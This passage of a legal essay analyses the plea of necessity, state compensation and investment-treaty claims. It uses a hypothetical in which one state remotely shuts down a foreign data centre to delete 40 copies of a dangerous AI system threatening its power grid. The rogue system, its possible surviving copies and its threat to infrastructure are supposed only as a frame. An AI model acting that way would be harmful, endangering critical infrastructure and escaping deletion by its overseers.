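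The tribunal in *EDF v. Argentina* did not separate the duty to resume compliance from the duty to compensate. It expected a state pleading necessity to restore the earlier situation or pay compensation. A review committee agreed, reasoning that necessity is temporary. As Paddeu objects, the temporary nature of necessity explains why the state must start complying again, but not who bears the losses from the emergency itself.

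### When the necessity ends

Option 1 could be over within hours, and once the 40 instances are gone A has no reason to stay in H's servers. Option 2 is harder to end because cutting the power doesn't delete the instances. They might start again with the machines, so A would want to keep the building's power off until somebody could isolate them.

The necessity can end while the danger remains, for example if H's court issues its order and the company's engineers are ready to remove the instances.

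The emergency can also end in stages. The International Law Commission included the words "to the extent" to cover emergencies that ease gradually and allow a state to perform part of its obligation. If State A's engineers find after ten hours that all 40 instances are in two rows of racks, and that those rows can be kept off separately, A has to let the rest of the building restart.

The case is harder when A cannot be sure that it deleted every copy, because a government could use that doubt to stay in H's servers indefinitely. Article 27 does not mention surviving copies, but nothing in it suggests that a state needs less evidence to continue an operation than to begin one. A sensible test is whether A's current evidence would justify starting the operation today.

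Suppose A puts the chance that a copy survived at 10 per cent, and its scan would find a surviving copy 95 per cent of the time. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = about 0.6 per cent

A second clean scan using an independent method would reduce the chance that a copy survives to about 0.03 per cent. Repeating the same scan might barely reduce it, since a copy that escaped once would probably escape again. At 10 per cent, A could argue for staying the hour or two that a scan takes. At 0.6 per cent, A should leave, because a surviving copy is then a mere possibility, which cannot support the plea.

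State A's fear that a copy has reached another country does not justify keeping control of machines in H. If A wants to keep monitoring H's data centre, it should ask for H's consent, and H's own engineers could do the monitoring. If a copy reappeared there, A would need a new plea of necessity based on the new facts.

### Handing back the servers

A has a legal duty to stop, because the commentary treats ending the conduct as part of complying with the obligation. The same duty requires A to return control of the servers. If A changed the administrators' passwords to keep the AI system out, it continues to interfere in H until the company can get back into its own machines.

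A also has to remove its access tools, because it could hardly claim that it still needs them to save its grid. A government with a permissive view of remote access might still argue that a dormant tool harms nobody.

Article 27 does not itself require a state to help restore lost data. The International Law Commission notes that a state may have to restore the earlier situation after a lawful activity, but leaves this to separate primary rules. If A's plea succeeds, helping to restore the hospital records is therefore good practice, unless an agreement with H makes it a duty. If the plea fails, restoring the records is part of the reparation that A owes.

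Article 27 also does not require A to preserve evidence, but A will need it because deleting the instances destroys the best record of what the system was about to do. A could log every command it sends, record what the instances were running before it deletes them, and give H a sealed copy of both. Keeping a complete copy of the system would provide better evidence but would be riskier, since the copy could escape and H might suspect that A wanted it for other purposes.

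A should also give the company a list of every change it made. Without one, the company's engineers would have to check the whole building before they could trust it, and H's hospitals would wait longer for service to return. This too is a proposal, not existing law.

### Whether the acting state has to pay

The argument for always paying compensation is that the host is innocent. According to the International Law Commission, a state that never had to compensate might try to shift the burden of defending its own interests onto "an innocent third State". Ago and Crawford supported a duty to pay. Paddeu finds that, among the governments that commented on the drafts, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom explicitly accepted that such a duty could arise in cases of necessity. Russia, however, assumed that the plea removes responsibility without making the act lawful.

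In the Danube case, Hungary conceded the duty to pay compensation. Slovakia agreed that fairness required payment, but warned that states might escape their obligations by paying. That risk seems small as long as courts apply Article 25 strictly, because an offer of money does not make a peril imminent or remove a lawful alternative.

The Commission called compensation a proper condition for relying on a defence "in certain cases", but it set no rule and left the state pleading necessity to agree with the affected states on whether to pay and how much. If the law provides nothing more, A owes only what it has promised, and it has the least reason to promise anything once its grid is safe. The tribunals in two of the Argentine cases, *Enron* and *Sempra*, held that a tribunal decides when the parties cannot agree, but did not explain where that power comes from. H should therefore get A's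 promise in writing before the operation, while A still wants H's help. The agreement would then create the duty to pay, and H would not need Article 27.

Other governments denied that a state owes any compensation. France rejected it after any successful defence, and Chile rejected it for necessity in 1980. Argentina and Zimbabwe took the same position when investors sued them. The reasoning is that a valid plea makes the act lawful, and people who act lawfully do not normally pay for the losses they cause. Austria did not go as far, but feared that a loosely worded clause could weaken the defences.

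This reasoning depends on necessity being a justification. If it is only an excuse, as Aust holds, A's operation remains wrongful, and a payment for material loss would be a reduced form of reparation. H's lawyers therefore have a financial reason to argue that necessity is only an excuse.

Paddeu, who treats necessity as a justification, concludes that customary law contains no duty to pay compensation. Just over a dozen of nearly 200 states have expressed a view, and they disagree. Paddeu accepts that a rule for such rare events might require less state practice, but still finds too little.

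The older cases do not settle what compensation a state owes when it acts out of necessity. When Britain seized the *Neptune*'s rice in 1795, it paid the invoice price plus 10 per cent, but the owner wanted what the rice would have fetched in Bordeaux. One commissioner, Pinkney, thought that Britain might be able to force a sale in an emergency, but not on worse terms than the owner could have got elsewhere. The other four did not endorse this view, and the commission could apply justice and equity as well as law. In 1900 an arbitrator called full compensation "the law the world over" after a Nicaraguan general took two American traders' tugboats to move troops, but Nicaragua had already stopped contesting liability.

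In one letter of the *Caroline* correspondence, Lord Ashburton wrote that if the boat's owner had been using it innocently, "compensation for its loss might perhaps have been admitted". He then had the letter replaced with a version that omitted the passage. The passage would help H's data-centre company, which did not know what it was renting its servers to, but a tentative concession that a government withdrew is poor evidence of a legal duty to compensate.

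Paddeu's argument about customary law is convincing, but it does not make refusing to pay fair. Paddeu notes that many scholars consider compensation fair even though they disagree about the law. A government that expects to need other states' cooperation again has good reason to offer compensation.

The law may become clearer, because in 2025 the Commission took up the topic of compensation for wrongful acts, with Martins Paparinskis as special rapporteur. Chile has proposed including Article 27(b), 46 years after it opposed such payments in cases of necessity. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, supported the proposal in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026), pointing out that leaving compensation to agreement between states does not work when the injured party is a private investor. The proposal fits the topic awkwardly, because a valid plea of necessity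 means that the act was not wrongful. The work was still in progress in June 2026, according to the International Law Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*.

### Full reparation and material loss

If A's plea fails, A owes full reparation, which the International Law Commission divides into restitution, compensation and satisfaction (such as an apology). Under Article 36, compensation covers "any financially assessable damage including loss of profits insofar as it is established". Even these rules give little guidance on how to calculate the amount owed. Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls them strikingly thin and abstract.

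Article 27(b), which applies if the plea succeeds, mentions only "material loss". The commentary describes this as narrower than damage but does not list what it excludes. The term clearly does not cover an apology. Whether it covers lost profits is doubtful, because the commentary refers to adjusting losses and Article 27, unlike Article 36, does not mention profits. If a hospital postpones an operation, the patient's extra medical bills and lost wages look like material loss, but the pain of waiting does not. Oyarzábal notes that human rights courts routinely award money for suffering, so the patient might recover more there, if such a court had jurisdiction over A.

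### The bill for a two-day shutdown

Suppose A chooses option 2, and H's hospitals have good enough backups to keep treating patients at extra cost. The figures here are illustrative.

| Loss | Amount | Link to the shutdown | State most likely to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, repairing and restarting the data centre | $2 million | Direct | P |
| The company's lost revenue | $1 million | Direct | P |
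| Extra costs of H's hospitals | $10 million | Direct | H |
| Emergency costs of T's banks and payment operator | $4 million | Probably direct | T |
| Lost profits of shops in T | $5 million | Probably remote | T |
| Customers who leave the data centre within a year | $6 million | Remote | P |

The company would have earned $1.2 million in the two days, but it saved $0.2 million on electricity. The hospital figure is based on an assumption that 50 hospitals each spent an extra $100,000 a day. Shops in T missed $60 million of sales, but customers made $40 million of those purchases later, and a quarter of the remaining $20 million would have been profit.

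The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. The hospitals' costs easily meet that test, and A knew that their records were in the building. The shops' losses depend on how T's banks and shoppers reacted. Customers might leave the data centre because of the news that it had hosted a dangerous AI system, in which case A did not cause the centre's loss.

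If the plea fails, A owes about $17 million for the direct losses, and up to $28 million if the claimants can prove the rest. If the plea succeeds and A has agreed to cover material loss, A owes $16 million, or $17 million if the company's lost revenue counts as material loss. If the plea succeeds and there is no agreement, A owes nothing, provided Paddeu is right about customary international law.

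A can also owe full reparation for part of the shutdown. Suppose H's court order arrives after 36 hours and the company is ready to act on it, but A keeps the building off for the full 48. The plea does not cover the last 12 hours. The direct losses that grow with time come to $15 million over the 48 hours, so a quarter of them, $3.75 million, falls outside the plea. The share could be higher if the hospitals' backups worked less well towards the end. If restoration is slow, each further day without records would cost the hospitals $5 million, far more than a team of A's engineers would cost.

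Getting compensation to those who suffered the loss is a separate problem, because a state can normally claim only for its own nationals, who must usually try the local courts first. The company is a national of P, but the duty that A most obviously breached was owed to H. H may therefore be unable to claim for the company's loss, and P may be unable to show that A breached a duty owed to P. If the company runs the building through a subsidiary incorporated in H, H could claim for the subsidiary. Otherwise P would need to rely on an obligation that A owed to P, perhaps under an investment treaty.

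T may also have suffered a loss without a breach. It could point out that the commentary on Article 27(b) refers to loss suffered by "any State directly affected", which is broad enough to include a country whose payments have stopped. But A could answer that Article 27(b) does not entitle anyone to payment.

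## Investment-treaty claims by data-centre owners

If P cannot claim for its company's losses, the company may be able to claim for itself under an investment treaty. Two states sign such a treaty to protect each other's investors, and most of these treaties let an investor take the other state to arbitration without its own government's help. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, where a tribunal of three arbitrators can order the state to pay damages. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AES v. Argentina ICSID Award* reports that investors have brought more than 59 ICSID cases against Argentina, most of them over its economic crisis of 2001 and 2002. The plea of necessity has been tested more often over that crisis than over any other event.

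### Why a claim against A would probably fail

If the company sued A, which did the damage, it would probably lose before the tribunal reached the question of necessity. A tribunal first has to check that the treaty covers the investor, the asset, the time and the place. The treaty between the United States and Argentina, for example, covers investments "in the territory of one Party" that belong to investors from the other. The data centre is in H, so it is not an investment in A's territory, even if the officials who shut it down were in A.

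After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian companies that had lost property there sued Russia under a 1998 investment treaty between the two countries. *Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*, a study of these cases, counts eleven by July 2025. In every public award, the tribunal read Russia's "territory" to include any area under Russian jurisdiction or control, whether or not Russia had legal title to it. Courts in the Netherlands, Switzerland and France reviewed seven of the cases and agreed that the treaty applied in Crimea.

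The company could argue that A controlled the data centre for two days, but A would control some machines, not an area. H's police could still enter the building, and H's courts and tax office would still have authority over the company.

The tribunals' reasons do not apply to A either. Several thought that a narrower reading would create a "legal void" in Crimea, but in H any investment treaty between P and H still protects the data centre. At least five tribunals also held that Russia could not claim Crimea as its own while denying its treaty obligations there, but A does not claim any part of H. In one Crimea case, an arbitrator dissented partly because the assets had begun as domestic investments by Ukrainians, which the treaty had never protected. That objection would be at least as strong here, because the company never invested in A.

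The answer could change if A's soldiers occupied the site and ran it for months. It could also depend on how A's treaty with P defines "territory", since some treaties define it simply as the area where a state exercises jurisdiction.

### What H has promised the company

A claim against H is likelier to get a hearing, provided that P and H have a treaty. Three common promises matter most:

- H may not expropriate the investment, meaning take it or destroy nearly all its value, without compensation.
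- H must give the investment fair and equitable treatment.
- H must give it full protection and security, which usually means taking reasonable care to protect it from harm by others.

A two-day shutdown is unlikely to be an expropriation. In *LG&E*, one of the Argentine cases, the tribunal required a permanent and severe deprivation, or an almost complete loss of value. In its decision, published by ICSID, it found neither, because the investors had kept their shares and the value of the underlying business had recovered. Destroying the hardware would come closer to expropriation, though H could answer that the company still had its building, customers and perhaps insurance.

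Fair and equitable treatment is a vaguer standard. The *CMS* tribunal thought it included a stable legal and business environment. In 2025 the *AES* tribunal, applying the same treaty, found that the standard did not promise unchanging law but did ban arbitrary measures. The later reading suits an emergency better, because H cannot promise that no emergency will ever arise in a data centre.

H may also face more than one claimant. The tribunal let CMS sue over the losses of an Argentine company in which it owned only about 30 per cent. Many shareholders can therefore bring separate claims over the same treatment of one company (IISD, *CMS v. Argentina*, 2011).

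### Five cases about one crisis

In the early 1990s Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar and sold its state gas monopoly to private investors. According to CMS, the rules let gas companies set their prices in dollars and raise them every six months in line with US producer prices. In January 2002, with the economy collapsing, an emergency law ended both rights and converted the prices into pesos at one peso to the dollar, just as the peso was losing much of its value.

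By then unemployment was almost 25 per cent, and nearly half the population lived in poverty. The central bank had lost $11 billion of its reserves in three months. The government had limited withdrawals from bank accounts, and dozens of people had died in the riots that followed. American investors sued under the treaty between the United States and Argentina, and five of the early cases ended as follows.

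| Case | Did Argentina's emergency defence succeed? | Damages before interest | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | No | $133.2 million | One ruling annulled in 2007, but the damages stood |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Yes, for almost 17 months | More than $50 million, for other periods | None |
| *Enron* (2007) | No | $106.2 million | Partial, in 2010 |
| *Sempra* (2007) | No | $128 million | Full, in 2010 |
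| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Yes, except for one measure | $2.8 million of the $46.4 million claimed | None |

The *CMS* and *LG&E* awards are the hardest to reconcile. Both cases were about gas prices and the same emergency law, and Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals.

The *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals applied the "only way" requirement differently. The *CMS* tribunal compared Argentina's measures with alternatives, such as adopting the dollar outright or subsidising poor households, and was not convinced that the measures were the only means of responding. The *LG&E* tribunal accepted that a recovery plan could be written in several ways, but held that some plan covering the whole economy was the only means of responding and that any such plan had to deal with utility prices.

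The same disagreement could decide a case about servers. The state would argue that it had to stop the AI system, and the company would reply that the state did not have to shut down the whole building. The company's description is closer to the text of Article 25, which applies the test to the "act" that breached the obligation, and to the International Court of Justice's focus on the route of Israel's wall. If a government could describe its act as loosely as the *LG&E* tribunal did, almost any measure would count as part of the "only way" to respond to an emergency. The looser description does, however, let a tribunal judge an emergency plan as a whole.

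The tribunals also disagreed about how bad the crisis had to be. The *CMS* tribunal found the crisis severe but short of total economic and social collapse. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal rejected total collapse as the standard, saying there was "no point in having such protection if there is nothing left to protect". That is surely right, because the plea would be useless to a state that had to wait for a blackout before it could protect its grid.

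The *CMS* tribunal found that Argentina had contributed to its crisis through government policy going back to the 1980s, whereas the *LG&E* tribunal did not hold Argentina responsible for it.

### Who bore the losses

In *CMS*, the tribunal added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. It read this duty into Article 27, but the committee that reviewed the award corrected that reading.

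The *LG&E* tribunal instead made the investors bear their losses from 1 December 2001, when the government announced limits on bank withdrawals, to 26 April 2003, which the tribunal took as the date of President Kirchner's election. Argentina's obligations resumed the next day. Argentina did not then restore the old pricing system, so it had to pay for losses after that period, as well as for some from before December 2001. IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts the total at more than $50 million.

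The tribunal gave little reason for its choice except that necessity removed the wrongfulness of the measures. That reason does not settle who should bear the loss, because Article 27 raises the question specifically for acts that are not wrongful.

### A security exception is not the plea of necessity

Much of the confusion came from Article XI of the treaty. It says the treaty "shall not preclude" measures necessary to maintain public order, to fulfil a state's obligations concerning international peace and security, or to protect "its own essential security interests". Many investment treaties contain no such clause, so the company's lawyers would have to check whether the treaty between P and H has one.

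The exception in Article XI has different conditions from the customary plea. It does not mention a grave and imminent peril, harm to other states' essential interests, or the state's own contribution to the emergency. It requires a measure to be "necessary", but does not expressly require it to be the only means available.

A measure that falls within the treaty's exception does not breach the treaty, so the question of compensation does not arise. The plea of necessity matters only if there is a breach, and it leaves open whether the state must pay compensation.

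The *CMS* tribunal read the conditions of Article 25 into Article XI and rejected both defences together. In 2007 the annulment committee called this a manifest error of law and said the tribunal had made another by never examining whether Argentina met Article XI's own conditions. The criticism carried weight because Crawford, the Commission's last rapporteur on the Articles, sat on the committee. But an annulment committee, unlike a court of appeal, cannot correct an ordinary legal mistake. The committee decided that the tribunal had applied Article XI, although badly, and annulled only a separate ruling about Argentina's obligations under the gas licence.

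Three years later another committee annulled the whole *Sempra* award because the tribunal had not applied Article XI at all, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* (2010). The *CMS* tribunal had made much the same mistake, but its committee saw a rule badly applied rather than ignored, so CMS kept its $133.2 million while Sempra lost its $128 million. The *Enron* committee took a third approach, objecting to the tribunal's reliance on an economist.

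Kurtz (2007), in *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions*, describes two ways the *CMS* committee thought the treaty exception and the customary plea of necessity might fit together. One treats both as rules about whether the state did wrong, with the treaty taking priority because it is more specific. Kurtz warns that a tribunal could then still use custom to interpret the word "necessary", which would bring back the "only way" test. The other treats custom as a secondary rule, which a tribunal considers only if the exception fails and the state has breached the treaty. The second approach seems better because it matches how the plea works everywhere else. It also gives the state two chances to defend itself, or what Sloane calls "two bites at the apple".

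In *Continental Casualty*, the tribunal kept the two defences apart and borrowed its test of necessity from world trade law. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011) explains that a measure must do much more than contribute to its goal, though it need not be indispensable. The tribunal weighs the importance of the interest, how far the measure helps and how much it harms commerce, then asks whether the state had a reasonable alternative. An alternative with prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties does not count.

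The customary plea does not excuse a state for choosing a breach to avoid the high cost of running a grid by hand, but under the *Continental Casualty* test the state could argue that the cost made that alternative unreasonable. The tribunal in that case also gave Argentina some latitude, since judges with hindsight should not be too exacting about decisions made in a grave crisis. It still decided for itself whether the measures were necessary, as did the *LG&E* tribunal, and neither accepted Argentina's argument that a state need only act in good faith.

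### Egypt in 2018 and Argentina in 2025

In *Unión Fenosa v. Egypt* (2018), a Spanish company complained about the gas supply to its plant at Damietta, which shut down during the economic crisis and protests of 2011. The tribunal found a breach of fair and equitable treatment and awarded more than $2 billion, according to IISD's *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant*. The tribunal rejected Egypt's plea of necessity. Lee, in *The 2011 Egyptian Revolution and the Defence of Necessity*, sees the award as continuing the strict approach to the "only way" requirement. One of the three arbitrators, Mark Clodfelter, dissented on jurisdiction, liability and damages. A revolution therefore does not by itself establish necessity, and neither would the discovery of a dangerous AI system.

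In *AES v. Argentina*, an American electricity company filed its claim in 2002, but the parties suspended the case for almost 14 years. In May 2025 the tribunal awarded the company $715.9 million. Unlike the *CMS* tribunal, it gave separate reasons for rejecting each defence. The treaty exception failed mainly because most of the measures came after May 2003, when the crisis was over. The tribunal said that the customary plea was not a "blank check" for difficult situations, and rejected it because Argentina had contributed to the crisis and could have considered other responses.

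Tribunals have decided four of the crisis cases for Argentina and 19 against it, by Kluwer Arbitration Blog's count. *LG&E* is therefore a weak precedent for a state that pleads necessity. It is weaker still as authority on Article 25, because the tribunal based its decision on the treaty's exception and said its analysis of Article 25 would not have been enough on its own to establish the defence.

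### A data centre on the state's own soil

These awards apply most directly to a government that finds the dangerous system on its own territory. Suppose the 40 copies are instead in a data centre in A, still owned by the company from P. A can shut it down without violating another state's territory. Because the investment is now in A, the company can sue A under a treaty between A and P, and A can rely on any security exception in that treaty. A's national grid is at least as good a candidate for an essential security interest as Argentina's economy was.

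A's greatest risk would be keeping the data centre closed for too long. Tribunals that disagreed about much else agreed that a state's protection lasts only as long as the emergency. The *LG&E* tribunal held that Argentina's protection ended on a particular day, and the *Continental Casualty* tribunal refused to excuse a debt restructuring in December 2004 because Argentina's finances were by then returning to normal. The *AES* tribunal reasoned similarly.

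Suppose the data centre normally earns $0.5 million a day after electricity costs. A's engineers remove the last copy of the AI system after three days, but A keeps the building closed for 90 days while it writes new safety rules. A tribunal that followed *LG&E* would make the company bear the first $1.5 million in losses. If keeping the building closed after the third day breached the treaty, A would owe the other $43.5 million. A may have good reasons for the rules, but it would have to defend them as ordinary regulation.

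### If H cooperates with A

In the worked case, the data centre is in H. Suppose H uses emergency powers to approve option 2, and A shuts the data centre down remotely for two days. Because H consented, A needs no excuse for entering H's systems. That consent does not help H against a claim by the company, because H itself chose to approve the shutdown of an investment it had promised to protect.

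H's best defence is that it did not breach the treaty, because it acted on evidence, for two days, against a program that threatened lives. The company would reply that H bypassed its own courts, which needed five days, and shut down thousands of machines because of 40. H's defence would be stronger if its law clearly allowed the order, and if it showed the company the evidence and first asked whether the company could isolate the 40 servers itself.

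If the tribunal found a breach, H would struggle to rely on an exception worded like Article XI, which protects a state's "own" essential security interests, because the grid in danger is A's. H would have to show a danger to itself, for instance that the system could also attack H's grid or that A was likely to use force if H did nothing. If the UN Security Council had ordered the shutdown, H could rely on the part of the clause about international peace and security. It is also uncertain whether a state can plead necessity under customary law to protect another state's grid. H could therefore have a weaker defence than A, the state it is helping.

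H might try to avoid a claim by getting the company's consent. If the data centre belongs to a local subsidiary, H needs a clear waiver from the parent in P as well. When Argentina argued that AES had given up its claims through agreements with the government, the tribunal answered that a waiver by AES's Argentine subsidiary would not waive the American parent's own rights under the treaty.

Some treaties also require equal treatment after an emergency. Under the treaty between the United States and Argentina, a state that takes measures to deal with losses from a national emergency must treat foreign investors at least as well as its own. Under a similar clause, H could not compensate local cloud companies for the shutdown without also compensating the one from P.

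For a two-day shutdown, the company might not think a claim worthwhile. Its direct losses in the illustrative bill were $3 million, or $9 million including the loss of customers who left. In *AES*, the company's eligible legal fees were almost $20 million, and the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay 80 per cent of them, or $15.8 million. A smaller case would cost less, but H should worry more about option 3 or a long closure. Before consenting to either, H should ask A to promise in writing to cover any award the company wins, because H could otherwise have to pay it.

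### If H stands by

If H neither consents nor intervenes, and A shuts the building down anyway, the company would probably rely on the treaty's guarantee of full protection and security. It would argue that H knew about the 40 servers, could have isolated them on the first day and, by failing to do so, gave A a reason to shut down the rest of the building.

A tribunal would ask what a reasonable government could have done in three days, because H did not guarantee that nobody would harm the data centre. If H learned of A's operation only when the machines shut down, it probably did not breach its duty. If A had announced the shutdown a day earlier and H's officials had ignored the message, the company's claim would be much stronger. H might also argue that the promise covers only physical protection, and tribunals have disagreed on this point.

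H could also argue that it had no duty to stop A if A's plea of necessity made the operation lawful. That argument is doubtful, because the plea concerns A's obligations to H, while the company's claim is about H's obligations to an investor from P. A valid plea might still affect what a tribunal considers reasonable, since it would be harsh to blame H for failing to block an operation that was the only way to prevent a national blackout.

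H could hardly plead necessity for its own inaction. Madagascar tried that argument and failed. H would do better to argue that the company helped to cause its own loss. If the company refused to suspend the 40 instances when it could have done so in minutes, a tribunal could reduce the damages or reject the claim.

H's safest course is to have the 40 servers isolated quickly, under whatever emergency power its law provides, while its court considers whether to delete the copies. The company would lose two days' rent on those machines, and A would no longer have a reason to interfere with the rest of the building.
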